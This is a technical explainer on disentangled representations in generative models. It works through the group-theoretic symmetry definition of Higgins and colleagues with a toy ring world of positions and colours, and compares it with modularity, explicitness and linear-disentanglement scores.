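# Disentangled representations: the symmetry definition, and why separating attributes differs from separating objects

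## What generative models encode, and two ways of dividing the code

A disentangled representation is a numerical description of data, most often of an image, in which separate parts of the description correspond to separate ways the data can vary. If a ball in a photograph changes from red to green, the numbers for colour should change while those for the ball's position and size stay the same. The idea belongs to representation learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how models should transform raw input to make later computations easier. Researchers have pursued disentanglement since the early 1990s, but some want to separate the properties of objects, such as colour from position, while others want to separate the objects themselves, such as the ball from the box beside it.

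### Encoder, decoder and code

A computer stores a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels as 12,288 numbers, three for each pixel. Almost every setting of those numbers looks like coloured noise. Pictures of a ball in a room make up a tiny fraction of the possible settings, and a few facts, such as the ball's position, size and colour and the lighting, mostly determine which picture it is. A latent representation, or code, is a short list of numbers, perhaps ten, that plays the same role as those facts.

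An encoder maps a picture to its code, and a decoder maps a code back to a picture. Together they form an autoencoder. Both are usually neural networks, which are formulas with many adjustable constants. In training, a program encodes a picture, decodes the result, measures how far the output differs from the original, and adjusts every constant slightly to shrink the difference. It repeats this over a large collection of pictures. Since ten numbers cannot hold 12,288 arbitrary values, the code has to hold whatever distinguishes one picture in the collection from another.

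A decoder can also turn new codes, ones that no picture produced, into new pictures, which is why such models are called generative. According to *Generative modelling in latent space* (2025), most current generators of images, sound and video rely on codes of this kind. Developers first train an autoencoder, then freeze it and train a second model on the codes alone, so that the second model uses little capacity on detail that people cannot perceive. These codes usually form a grid that mirrors the layout of the picture. The older variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a range of likely codes for each picture, typically compresses the whole picture into a single list, and much of the research on disentanglement grew up around that design.

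This training does not assign a meaning to any individual number in the code. Suppose the pictures differ only in the ball's position *p* and size *s*. One autoencoder might store *p* and *s*, and another *p* + *s* and *p* − *s*. The second decoder can recover position and size by simple arithmetic, so both models reproduce every picture equally well. But the second code is entangled, because a change of size alters both numbers.

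Researchers usually find out what a number in the code does by running a latent traversal. *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (2025) describes this as encoding a sample picture, changing one number of its code in small steps while holding the others constant, and decoding at each step. This produces a strip of pictures for each number. For the code that stores *p* and *s*, one strip shows a ball sliding at constant size and the other shows a ball growing in place. For the entangled code, the ball slides and grows in the first strip, and slides and shrinks in the second. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025) gives a real example from Shapes3D, a collection of computer-drawn scenes. In one strip the angle changes while the colours and the object's size and shape stay the same, as desired. In another, several attributes change at once.

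A traversal is weaker evidence than it looks because it starts from one picture, and a number that controls only size near that picture may control something else near another. The conclusion also depends on the judgment of whoever inspects the strip.

### Where the idea came from

Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, looked for a way to learn what Barlow and colleagues had called factorial codes. A code is factorial if the input can be rebuilt from it and its symbols are statistically independent, so that the probability of an input is the product of the probabilities of its symbols. For example, suppose one symbol gives a ball's color and another its position. If a third of the pictures show a red ball and half show a ball on the left, then a sixth show a red ball on the left. For each unit of the code, Schmidhuber trained a predictor to guess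 the unit's value from the other units, and trained the unit to increase the predictor's error.

The word "disentangling" came later. In *Learning Deep Architectures for AI*, Bengio (2009) used "factors of variation" for aspects of data that can vary separately and often independently, such as an object's position, its orientation and the lighting. He suggested that each stage of a deep network might disentangle these factors a little better than the stage before. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) made disentangling a goal. They argued that because nobody knows in advance which factors a later task will need, the most robust approach is to disentangle as many as possible and discard as little information as is practical.

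The field had no test of success at this goal that everyone accepted. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, wrote that researchers disagreed about what the factors are, whether one factor may occupy several numbers, and whether the code should have one correct set of axes. They proposed a definition based on symmetry groups, but it did not settle the matter. The introduction to *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) still centers on the question of what exactly constitutes a "concept", its term for a factor.

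### Rows and columns

Take a picture of two balls and write down what it shows, with one row per object and one column per attribute.

| | Colour | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Ball A | red | 1 |
| Ball B | green | 3 |

A complete code must hold all four entries, and the designer chooses which to keep together. Attribute factorization separates the columns, so one part of the code holds the colours and another holds the positions. Object factorization separates the rows, so one part holds ball A's colour and position and another holds ball B's.

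Schmidhuber's criterion, statistical independence, does not distinguish between the two ways of dividing the code. He illustrated it with a scene of several objects whose positions are mutually independent, so different code symbols should represent the positions of different objects. Independence separates entries in different rows in that scene, but it also separates entries in different columns if a single ball's colour is independent of its position.

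What does distinguish rows from columns is how they recombine. Jung, Lee and Hong (2025), in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, describe attribute and object disentanglement as the two main streams of the field, and they start from the observation that the two kinds of part obey different rules when one mixes the codes of different pictures. Say that two pictures each have a code of two parts. If the parts are a colour and a position, a sensible mixture takes one colour and one position, each from either picture, which allows four mixtures. Two colours and no position describe nothing. If the parts are objects, any two of the four objects make a possible scene, which allows six. The reason is that object parts all draw on the same set of possible values, whereas each attribute part has a set of its own. (Jung and colleagues reserve "attribute" for a property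 of a whole scene, such as its artistic style, which in the table would be closer to a caption than to a column. The rule of one value of each kind holds for the columns of a single object too.)

The table still describes the same picture if we swap the two rows, but it describes no picture if we swap the entries "red" and "1" within a row. The number of rows varies from scene to scene, while the columns can stay the same. Rows are also added or removed whole, because an object's colour and position enter and leave the scene with it.

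A code that separates objects does not necessarily separate attributes, and the reverse is also true. With one part per object, a code may still mix colour with position inside each part. If it instead has one part per attribute, it may hold red, green, 1 and 3 without recording which colour goes with which position, an old difficulty known as the binding problem. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, therefore want information about different objects to stay apart, every object to be described in the same format, and attributes to be separate within each description. This keeps the whole grid of objects and attributes, with the same attribute columns for every object. Gandhi, Giri and colleagues (2026), in *LinSlot*, build a model on that grid. They write *c*<sub>*j,i*</sub> for the part of the code that holds attribute *j*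 of object *i*, and they assume that an attribute's values follow the same distribution for every object.

### A ring with five positions and five colours

The mathematics is easiest to see in a small world. In this example, one object sits on a ring of five positions, numbered 0 to 4 clockwise, and has one of five colours spaced evenly around the hue circle: red, yellow, green, blue and purple, also numbered 0 to 4. A state is a pair (*p*, *c*) of a position and a colour, so the world has 5 × 5 = 25 states. Higgins and colleagues use a larger grid world, in which an object moves up, down, left and right, changes hue in steps around a circle, and reappears at the opposite edge when it steps off the grid. The ring keeps only one axis of movement. In terms of the table, the ring world has one row and two columns, so object factorization has nothing to separate until a second object is added.

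Every possible change is a combination of two moves. "One step right" moves the object to the next position clockwise, returning it from position 4 to 0. "Next colour" advances the hue, returning it from purple to red. Both moves are symmetries, which *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) defines as transformations that leave some property of a thing unchanged. Here the unchanged property is the object's identity.

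A **group** is a set of transformations together with a way of combining them, subject to four conditions:

- Combining two members gives another member.
- The grouping of a longer combination makes no difference.
- One member does nothing.
- Every member has an inverse that undoes it.

The steps around the ring form a group with five members, namely zero, one, two, three and four steps right. Five steps make a full circuit and amount to zero, so four steps right undo one. This is the cyclic group of order 5, or *C*<sub>5</sub>, and the colour changes form another copy of it.

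The group specifies only how moves combine. A **group action** adds a rule for what each move does to the members of a set. On the states of the ring, one step right sends (*p*, *c*) to (*p* + 1, *c*), with 5 counting as 0. The do-nothing move must change nothing, and making two moves in turn must have the same effect as making their combination. For example, three steps from position 1 lead to position 4, and four more lead to position 3. The combined move of seven steps is the same as two steps, which also lead from position 1 to position 3. One group can act on several sets. One step right acts on the pictures of the ring by shifting a patch of coloured dots, and it may act on the codes of those pictures by changing some of their numbers.

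The **direct product** of two groups consists of all pairs with one member from each, and the two halves of a pair combine separately. For the ring, a pair (*a*, *b*) means *a* steps right and *b* colours onward. Making the move (2, 1) and then (4, 3) gives (6, 4), which is the same as (1, 4) because five steps right return to the start. The product *C*<sub>5</sub> × *C*<sub>5</sub> has 25 members, and exactly one of them takes red at position 0 to each of the 25 states. The order of the two kinds of move doesn't matter, so one step right and then one colour onward turns red at 0 into yellow at 1, and so does the reverse order.

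Some moves do interfere with each other. Suppose we add a flip that swaps position 1 with 4 and position 2 with 3 and leaves 0 in place. From position 0, a step right and then a flip lead to position 4, while a flip and then a step right lead to position 1. The steps and the flip together still form a group, with ten members, but it is not the direct product of the steps and the flip.

Now bring in the code. Suppose a model's code for a picture of the ring consists of two dial readings, one that turns 72 degrees per position and one that turns 72 degrees per colour. Green at position 3 has the code (216°, 144°). Move the object one step right and encode the new picture, and the code is (288°, 144°). Alternatively, encode the old picture and turn the first dial by 72 degrees, and the code is again (288°, 144°). A map with this property, for every move and every state, is **equivariant**. If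 *f* is the map from states to codes (by way of the picture), *g* a move and *w* a state, the condition reads

*f*(*g* · *w*) = *g* · *f*(*w*).

On the left, the move acts on the world. On the right, it acts on the code.

Equivariance fails, for example, if an encoder gives red at positions 1 and 2 the same code but gives red at position 3 a different one. One step right moves position 1 to 2 and position 2 to 3, so the corresponding rule on codes would have to both preserve the shared code and change it, which is impossible.

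A map is **invariant** under a move if the move doesn't change its output, so that *f*(*g* · *w*) = *f*(*w*). A map that outputs only the object's colour is invariant under steps around the ring, but not under colour changes. Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which the move acts on the output by doing nothing. It loses information, because the colour map reduces 25 states to five outputs, from which position can't be recovered. Higgins and colleagues recount that much research on object recognition deliberately discarded such information, treating changes of pose or lighting as a nuisance. For Bengio and colleagues, the central difference between disentangling and learning invariant features is that disentangling preserves information. In the two-dial code, the first dial is invariant under colour changes and the second under steps, but together they still distinguish all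 25 states.

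## The symmetry definition of a disentangled representation

An equivariant code changes in step with the world, but it may still mix colour with position. A two-number code is still equivariant if both numbers change in a regular way whenever the object changes colour. The definition that Higgins and colleagues proposed in 2018 therefore adds a condition on which part of the code each move may change.

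They took the idea from physics, where, they argue, the study of transformations has proved more fruitful than the study of objects. One of their examples is Murray Gell-Mann, who in 1962 predicted an unknown particle from a gap in a classification by symmetry. Experimenters observed it two years later. In machine learning, they wanted symmetries to replace "data generative factors", a phrase that nobody had pinned down. Under their proposal a factor is whatever one subgroup of the world's symmetries changes and the other subgroups leave alone. (A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group, such as the colour steps within *C*<sub>5</sub> × *C*<sub>5</sub>.)

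### States, pictures and codes

The definition starts from the set *W* of world states, the set *O* of observations, here pictures, and the set *Z* of codes. A generative process *b* turns a state into a picture, as a camera or a graphics program does. An inference process *h*, the encoder, turns the picture into a code. Applying *b* and then *h* gives a map *f* from *W* to *Z*. Someone who knows the states can study *f* directly, although the model receives only pictures.

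Suppose that a group *G* of symmetries acts on *W*, and that *G* is the direct product of subgroups *G*<sub>1</sub>, …, *G*<sub>*n*</sub>. The representation is disentangled with respect to this product if three conditions hold:

1. *G* also acts on *Z*.
2. *f* is equivariant between the action on *W* and the action on *Z*.
3. *Z* splits into parts *Z*<sub>1</sub>, …, *Z*<sub>*n*</sub>, and the moves in each subgroup *G*<sub>*i*</sub> change only the part *Z*<sub>*i*</sub>.

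With two subgroups, the split means that

(*g*<sub>1</sub>, *g*<sub>2</sub>) · (*z*<sub>1</sub>, *z*<sub>2</sub>) = (*g*<sub>1</sub> · *z*<sub>1</sub>, *g*<sub>2</sub> · *z*<sub>2</sub>).

The two-dial code of the ring world satisfies the definition. *W* has 25 states, *O* has 25 pictures, and *G* is the product of the position steps and the colour steps. *G* acts on *Z* by turning a dial 72 degrees for each step, and the code is equivariant under this action, as before. The split holds too, because each kind of step turns only its own dial.

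If *f* is injective, a suitable action always exists on the codes it produces. We can apply a move to a code by finding the state it came from, moving that state, and encoding the result. An encoder that gave the 25 pictures distinct random codes would therefore satisfy every condition except the split. If *f* is not injective, for instance because one object hides another and two states look alike, this procedure can fail. Higgins and colleagues respond that an observer can often resolve such cases by moving to get a better view.

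The definition doesn't restrict how many numbers a part contains or the rule by which a subgroup changes its part. When every rule is multiplication by a matrix, Higgins and colleagues call the result a linear disentangled representation.

### A trained model in a grid world

Higgins and colleagues trained an existing model on pictures of their grid world to see whether it came close to meeting the definition. The model was CCI-VAE, a variational autoencoder that Burgess, Higgins and colleagues developed in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018). Its training keeps the amount of information in the code near a target and gradually raises that target. In a simplified model of small white shapes, Burgess and colleagues found that a low target left room only for position, and that size, shape and rotation entered later, one after another. The hope is that each attribute is then encoded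 in its own number.

In the grid world, three numbers in the code were roughly proportional to the object's horizontal position *x*, vertical position *y* and colour *c*, so *f*(*x*, *y*, *c*) ≈ (λ<sub>*x*</sub>*x*, λ<sub>*y*</sub>*y*, λ<sub>*c*</sub>*c*). Latent traversals moved the object along one axis or changed its shade, and moving the object right and then up changed the code by the sum of the two separate shifts.

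The model did not capture the wrap-around. On the ring, such a code would store positions 0 to 4 as 0, λ, 2λ, 3λ and 4λ. Adding λ is correct for four of the five steps, but the step from position 4 back to 0 has to subtract 4λ, and adding λ repeatedly never leads back to the start. Higgins and colleagues point this out, and add that shifting a code by a constant is not a linear transformation, since a linear one leaves zero at zero. The same codes do satisfy the general definition if the action is instead "add λ, except at 4λ, where you return to 0".

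The model had no way to learn that rule. Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, repeated the experiment with position alone and again recovered *x* and *y* up to scale. They then trained a second network on transitions, each consisting of a picture, an action and the next picture, and this network did learn the wrap-around. They also proved that still pictures are not enough to determine what the moves do. In the ring world, five colours can be arranged around a circle in 24 orders. Each order makes "next colour" a different move, but all 24 worlds produce the same 25 pictures.

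The 2018 experiment is weak evidence. It used one model in one toy world, and Higgins and colleagues judged the match by eye, from traversals and plots of the codes.

### One group, many splits

A representation is disentangled only with respect to a particular decomposition of the group. The grid world's symmetries can be split into *x*, *y* and colour, or into position and colour. A code that mixes *x* and *y* in one part but keeps colour separate is disentangled for the second split but not the first. Higgins and colleagues count this as an advantage, because different tasks need different levels of detail.

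Other splits are less desirable. Suppose an encoder for the ring world stores *p* + *c* and *p* − *c* modulo 5, keeping only the remainder of each after division by 5. If the starting state is green at position 3, then *p* = 3 and *c* = 2.

| Move | New state | *p* + *c* | *p* − *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | green at 3 | 0 | 1 |
| One step right | green at 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Next colour | blue at 3 | 1 | 0 |
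| Both step together | blue at 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Both step oppositely | yellow at 4 | 0 | 3 |

The code is entangled with respect to the split into position and colour, because a step right changes both numbers, *p* + *c* and *p* − *c*, and so does a change of colour. It is disentangled with respect to a different split. Stepping forward in both position and colour changes only *p* + *c*, while stepping right and going back one colour changes only *p* − *c*. Repeating either move generates a subgroup with five members, and the whole group is the direct product of these two subgroups. For example, one step right equals three of the first move and three of the second, because the position advances by six, which is one modulo five, and the colour goes three forward and three back.

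The group *C*<sub>5</sub> × *C*<sub>5</sub> has six subgroups of five members, and any two of them give a valid split, so there are 15 possible splits. Only one of them separates position from colour, and nothing in the group's multiplication table distinguishes it from the other 14.

Higgins and colleagues do not require the parts of *Z* to line up with the numbers that the model stores, so a part may be a slanted direction in the space of codes. The autoencoder that stores a ball's position plus its size and its position minus its size looked entangled, but it is disentangled for position and size if the parts are the two diagonals. A change of position always moves its code along one diagonal, and a change of size always moves it along the other.

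Slanting the parts doesn't disentangle the ring code if it stores its remainders as ordinary numbers. At position 0 the five colours have the codes (0, 0), (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1). A position part would need a weighted sum of the two numbers that is the same for all five colours, but this is only possible if both weights are zero.

The 2018 paper wrongly states that a cyclic group splits into smaller ones whenever its order is not prime, and gives order 4 as the example. *C*<sub>4</sub> does not split, because in a product of two groups of order 2, making any move twice returns the object to its starting position, whereas a single step around a ring of four positions must be made four times before the object returns. *C*<sub>6</sub> does split, into the subgroups formed by the steps {0, 2, 4} and {0, 3}. For example, one step right is the same as four steps right plus three more.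 A cyclic group splits when its order has at least two different prime factors, which rules out 4, 8 and 9 as well as the primes.

The corrected example still supports the paper's point. A code for a ring of six positions could store the position's remainder after division by 2 in one part and its remainder after division by 3 in another. This code would be disentangled for the split of *C*<sub>6</sub>, although few people would consider the two remainders separate attributes.

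### Natural decompositions

Higgins and colleagues were aware of the difficulty, and they assume that the structure of the world determines a "natural" decomposition. For the grid world, they regard position and colour as natural, and a split that mixes them as possible but unnatural. They believe an agent can discover the natural decomposition through active perception, by acting and noticing which aspects of the world stay the same. For example, an agent that handles objects under gravity could learn to separate vertical from horizontal movement. They hope this will work better than the usual search for statistical independence in passively collected data.

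What makes a decomposition natural remains undefined, and finding one is left to future work. Acting in the world doesn't obviously supply the missing criterion. If a robot has one lever that moves the object around the ring and another that changes its colour, the position/colour split stands out. If instead one lever steps position and colour together and the other steps them in opposite directions, each lever changes a single number of the code (*p* + *c*, *p* − *c*), and the robot would have good reason to call that code natural. Real bodies may mostly have levers of the first kind, but that is a claim about bodies and environments which the definition does not contain.

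Caselles-Dupré and colleagues say it is unclear how to discover the symmetries of a world. Their working solution is to use the agent's actions as symmetries, which requires actions that each correspond to one symmetry. Later work has continued this approach. *Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space* (2025) gives each action its own part of the code, and its training penalises changes to features that the action should leave the same. *Learning Group Actions In Disentangled Latent Image Representations* (2025) describes a method that learns which parts of the code a transformation changes, so nobody has to mark them by hand. Both methods divide the code according to transformations that somebody has already identified.

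### Rotations, flips and walls

Some sets of symmetries cannot be split into independent parts. For example, a solid object can turn about a left–right, front–back or vertical axis, but a code cannot have an independent part for each axis because the order of the turns matters. Suppose an arrow points up. A quarter turn about the left–right axis tips it towards the front or the back, and a quarter turn about the front–back axis then only spins it in place. In the opposite order, the same turns leave the arrow pointing to one side.

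In a direct product, transformations from different subgroups can be applied in either order with the same result. But the order of rotations about different axes can change an object's final orientation. If the code had a separate part for each axis, rotations about different axes would change different parts, and either order would produce the same code. An equivariant encoder would then have to give the same code to two different orientations. The rotations about the three axes generate the full rotation group, SO(3), but SO(3) is not their direct product or the direct product of any two smaller groups.

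Orientation and colour do separate, however. Turning an object and then repainting it gives the same result as repainting it and then turning it, so the group of rotations and colour changes is SO(3) × *G*<sub>*c*</sub>, where *G*<sub>*c*</sub> contains the colour changes. A disentangled code then has one part for orientation, made up of several numbers, and one for colour. *Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion* (2020) notes a related limit on codes like the one CCI-VAE learned. Vectors can be added in any order with the same result, so a code in which every move adds a fixed vector cannot represent rotations in three dimensions, where order matters.

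The definition may be too strict in requiring a direct product. The steps around the ring and the flip that reverses the ring do not form one either, but flipping, stepping right and flipping back always amounts to a step left. The steps form a normal subgroup, meaning that making any move, taking a step and then undoing the move always amounts to a step. *Learning Conditionally Independent Transformations using Normal Subgroups in Group Theory* (2025) proposes this weaker relation as the basis for separating transformations, and reports a model that learned without labels to tell rotation from translation in image sequences. SO(3) cannot be separated even this way, since its only normal subgroups are the whole group and the one that contains only the do-nothing move.

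With a wall in the ring, the agent's actions no longer form a group. In *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world*, Dean, Alonso and Mondragón (2023) showed that an agent's actions form a group that acts on the world exactly when every action is possible in every state and has a single inverse that undoes it from every state. Suppose a wall stands between positions 4 and 0, and a blocked step leaves the object where it is. One step right then takes the object to position 4 from both 3 and 4. A step left undoes this if the object started at 3 but not if it started at 4, so no single action undoes it from every state.

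In a two-by-two grid that wraps around at the edges, Dean and colleagues counted four distinct moves. Adding one wall raised the count to 26 if blocked moves do nothing, and to 59 if the agent isn't allowed to attempt them. Neither of these larger collections is a group. Collections that include irreversible actions, such as eating something, aren't groups either. Dean and colleagues therefore restate equivariance and disentanglement for collections of moves that are not groups.

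### Modularity, compactness and explicitness

Before 2018, researchers mostly described disentanglement by listing desirable properties. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, named three. In a modular code, each number carries information about at most one factor. In a compact code, only one or a few numbers carry information about each factor. In an explicit code, a simple mapping, such as a linear one, recovers the value of each factor.

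Ridgeway and Mozer wanted to keep modularity and explicitness but drop compactness. Their example is an object's orientation θ, which can be encoded as one number, the angle, or as two, (sin θ, cos θ). The pair is less compact, but it gives similar codes to similar orientations, such as 359 degrees and 1 degree. They also argued that forcing a network to find a minimal code can cause training to get stuck in poor solutions.

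The symmetry definition is consistent with their view of compactness, since a part may contain one number or many. *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (2022) restates the definition and also allows this. The definition's central requirement is modularity, applied to subgroups instead of factors and to whole parts instead of single numbers. The two accounts differ on explicitness. Higgins and colleagues require a linear read-out only when the representation is linear. They write that, under their definition too, a code should capture all the factors, relative to the chosen decomposition, but their three conditions do not guarantee this.

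An encoder that ignores the picture and always outputs (0, 0) satisfies the definition if every move leaves the codes unchanged, which is a legitimate action. Moving the object and then encoding gives (0, 0), and so does encoding and then applying the move to the code, so equivariance holds. No colour step changes the position part, and no position step changes the colour part. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues proved more generally that a constant code is disentangled, even linearly, with respect to every decomposition.

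The original text says each part is "affected only by" its own subgroup, which one might read as requiring the subgroup to change its part. A constant code can satisfy even this reading. Suppose each part is a plane, each step of its subgroup rotates the plane by 72 degrees about the centre, and the code is always at the centre of both planes. Each subgroup affects its part because the rotations move every point except the centre, but the code stays fixed.

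This trick fails if one considers only the codes that the encoder produces, and Higgins and colleagues say they care only about those. In the ring world, that restriction would be enough. Because 5 is prime, a position part that gave two positions the same value would have to give all five the same value, and then the steps would not change it. But on a ring of six positions, a part that records only whether the position is odd or even changes with every step and ignores colour. It therefore satisfies the definition, even though it cannot distinguish the three odd positions from one another, or the three even ones.

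Zhang and Sugiyama (2023) explained the gap in *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement*. They used category theory, which describes mathematical structures through the maps between them, to express older definitions and the symmetry definition in one language. In the ring world, their requirements concern the map *m* from states to codes. This map is modular if *m*(*p*, *c*) = (*m*<sub>1</sub>(*p*), *m*<sub>2</sub>(*c*)), so that each part of the code depends on one attribute. It is explicit if some decoding map takes *m*(*p*, *c*) back to (*p*, *c*), which for ordinary sets means that *m* is injective. They showed that the symmetry definition is a special case of their scheme, with a counterpart of modularity but none of explicitness.

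Five codes for the ring world show that neither property implies the other. The outermost commas separate the parts of each code.

| Code of the state (*p*, *c*) | Modular | Explicit |
|---|---|---|
| (*p*, *c*) | yes | yes |
| (0, 0) | yes | no |
| (*p* + *c*, *p* − *c*) modulo 5 | no | yes |
| ((*p*, *c*), (*p*, *c*)) | no | yes |
| ((*p*, *p*), *c*) | yes | yes |

In the code that stores everything twice, a decoder can read position from one part and colour from the other, yet both parts change with every move. In a code that is both modular and explicit, each part changes only with its own attribute, and each attribute can be read from its own part alone. If *m*<sub>1</sub> gave positions 1 and 2 the same value, red at 1 and red at 2 would have the same code, and *m* would not be injective. So *m*<sub>1</sub> can be undone separately, and by the same argument so can *m*<sub>2</sub>.

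The code ((*p*, *p*), *c*) has a smaller defect. A position pair such as (1, 3) matches no state, so a latent traversal that changes only one copy of *p* gives a code that matches no state. Zhang and Sugiyama suggest that anyone who wants to traverse the codes should also require every code to match some state.

They offer two additions to repair the symmetry definition. The weaker one requires different moves to act differently on *Z*. This excludes the constant code on which every move does nothing, but it allows the constant code at the centre of the rotating planes, because the moves act differently on *Z* even though the encoder's output carries no information. The stronger one requires a decoding map to exist, which excludes both codes. It also seems the better choice because it states directly what we want from the code.

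Two differences from the earlier accounts remain. Zhang and Sugiyama accept any decoding map, even a look-up table of 25 entries, whereas Ridgeway and Mozer want a simple one. Ridgeway and Mozer also fix the parts of the code in advance, so the ball code that stores position plus size and position minus size is explicit but not modular. The same code is disentangled under the symmetry definition, which allows the parts to be slanted.

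Trained encoders rarely satisfy such conditions exactly, so a yes-or-no definition has limited use in practice. A follow-up paper, *Enriching Disentanglement* (Zhang and Sugiyama, 2023), turned the conditions into scores by replacing "equal" with a distance, "for all" with an operation such as a sum, and "there exists" with the smallest achievable value. The score for modularity is then the distance from *m* to the nearest modular map. One of the paper's examples sends the four states (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) to the codes (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6) and (7, 8). This map is injective but not modular. With squared distances and a sum, the nearest modular map sends the states to (2, 4), (2, 6), (6, 4) and (6, 6), and the score is 20. Every modular map scores 0, including a constant map, so explicitness needs its own score.

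## Linear disentangled representations and learning them from transformations

The symmetry definition lets a move change its part of the code by any rule, even an awkward one like "add λ, except at 4λ, where you return to 0". The much stricter linear version requires each move to multiply the code by a matrix, a table of numbers that turns one list into another by weighted sums. This restriction affects how many numbers an attribute needs, and it gives researchers something definite to train and score.

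### Moves as matrices

In mathematics, a **group representation** assigns an invertible matrix ρ(*g*) to every move *g* in a group. The do-nothing move gets the identity matrix, which leaves every list unchanged, and the matrix of a combined move is the product of the separate matrices, ρ(*gh*) = ρ(*g*)ρ(*h*). (In "disentangled representation", the word "representation" means a code instead.) For the steps around the ring, the matrix for one step right determines all the others. The matrix for two steps right is its square, and its fifth power must be the identity because five steps lead back to the start.

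For example, position *p* can be written as a list of five numbers with a 1 in place *p* and 0 elsewhere. A 5 by 5 matrix can then represent one step right by shifting every entry along one place and moving the last entry to the front. A list of five equal entries is the same after any step. Such lists form an invariant subspace, meaning a subspace that every matrix in the representation maps into itself. A matrix representation is **irreducible** if its only invariant subspaces are the whole space and the single point at zero. The five-number representation is reducible because it splits into a line whose points stay fixed, a plane that each step rotates by 72 degrees, and a plane that each step rotates by 144 degrees.

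A **direct sum** joins small matrix representations into a larger one by placing their matrices along the diagonal of a bigger matrix and filling the rest with zeros, so that each block acts only on its own part of the list. Higgins and colleagues recall that every matrix representation of a finite group is a direct sum of irreducible ones, and that these pieces are always the same, apart from their order and the choice of axes.

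The linear definition follows directly. Take a group that is the product of *G*<sub>1</sub> and *G*<sub>2</sub>. An equivariant code is linearly disentangled for this split if its space divides into subspaces *Z*<sub>1</sub> and *Z*<sub>2</sub>, and the matrix for every move is a direct sum of one matrix for each half of the move:

ρ(*g*<sub>1</sub>, *g*<sub>2</sub>)(*v*<sub>1</sub>, *v*<sub>2</sub>) = (ρ<sub>1</sub>(*g*<sub>1</sub>)*v*<sub>1</sub>, ρ<sub>2</sub>(*g*<sub>2</sub>)*v*<sub>2</sub>).

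This excludes irreducible pieces on which both subgroups act nontrivially. Such pieces are common. Over the complex numbers, every irreducible representation of a product group is a **tensor product**, which multiplies each entry of a list for one subgroup by each entry of a list for the other. In the ring world, let *P* = 72*p* and *C* = 72*c* be the angles, in degrees, that stand for position and colour. The four products cos *P* cos *C*, cos *P* sin *C*, sin *P* cos *C* and sin *P* sin *C* make a usable code. It gives all 25 states different values, and one matrix carries out a step right and another a change of colour. But a change of colour moves every point of this four-dimensional space except zero, so no part of the code can belong to position alone.

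By the addition formulas for sines and cosines, the four products hold the same information as one point at angle *P* + *C* and another at angle *P* − *C*. This is the code (*p* + *c*, *p* − *c*) again, with each coordinate placed on a circle, and it is still disentangled only for the split into joint steps and opposite steps. A tensor product doesn't break disentanglement when one of its two factors is trivial, because then only one subgroup changes it.

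### The ring world on two circles

A linear code that does separate position from colour puts each attribute on a circle of its own:

*f*(*p*, *c*) = (cos *P*, sin *P*, cos *C*, sin *C*).

Higgins and colleagues give the same construction for their grid world, with one complex number, or two real ones, for each of *x*, *y* and colour. In the ring world, green at position 3 has the angles 216° and 144°, so its code is about (−0.81, −0.59, −0.81, 0.59). One step right multiplies the code by the matrix

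```
cos 72°   −sin 72°   0   0
sin 72°    cos 72°   0   0
0          0         1   0
0          0         0   1
```

which gives (0.31, −0.95, −0.81, 0.59), the code of green at position 4. The matrix for "next colour" has the same two blocks in the opposite order. The step from position 4 back to 0 now needs no special rule, since turning by 72 degrees from 288° arrives at 360°, which is where the circle began.

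Two numbers per attribute is the minimum here. A matrix acting on a single number multiplies it by a constant, and five multiplications must return the number to its original value. The only real number whose fifth power is 1 is 1, so a step would leave the number unchanged. On a ring with an even number of positions, the constant could also be −1, but the number would then distinguish only odd positions from even ones. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues proved the matching result for a grid world with only *x* and *y*, where a linear disentangled code needs four numbers even though two are enough to specify the object's position.

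As under the general definition, the subspaces need not line up with the coordinate axes, so anyone inspecting a trained model has to look for the two planes before judging whether its representation is disentangled.

Higgins and colleagues expect linearity to help an agent learn how its world changes from less data. On the ring, the block for one step right has four unknown numbers, which two observed transitions, from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2, determine. The matrix then correctly predicts the unobserved step from 4 to 0. If positions are stored in a row, as CCI-VAE stored them, the same two transitions fit a constant shift, which gives the wrong result for that step. Linearity also lets an agent make long forecasts with little compute, since a sequence of moves is a product of matrices, and it simplifies planning, since the angle between two points on a circle gives the number of steps between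 them. All of this requires an encoder that already puts the pictures in the right places on the circles, which is hard to learn.

### Scoring trained models

Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement*, turned the linear definition into a score. For the ring world, it works as follows. Take red at position 0 as the base state, *w*<sub>0</sub>. Exactly one move *g* leads from it to each state. Encode the picture of each state, then multiply its code by the matrix that undoes the move. If the code is equivariant, all 25 results land on the code of red at 0. If it isn't, they scatter, and the score is the average squared distance from their mean *M*:

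*D* = min<sub>ρ</sub> average<sub>*g*</sub> ‖ρ(*g*)<sup>−1</sup> *f*(*g* · *w*<sub>0</sub>) − *M*‖².

The minimum is over all linearly disentangled choices of matrices, and a rescaling prevents a code from scoring well just because it is small. A score of zero is perfect, and higher scores are worse.

Nobody can try every choice of matrices, so Tonnaer and colleagues compute an upper bound on the score for attributes that go round in a circle. For each attribute, they subtract the average code over its values to isolate the variation it causes. They then find the plane that contains most of this variation, try whole-number turning rates from −10 to 10, and keep the one that gives the least scatter. Because the result is an upper bound, a score near zero is stronger evidence than a high one, which could partly reflect a badly chosen plane.

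Like the definition, the score doesn't rule out a constant code. Such a code gets a perfect score of zero, because identity matrices leave all its points in one place. The score is therefore meaningful only alongside a check that the decoder can still reconstruct the images.

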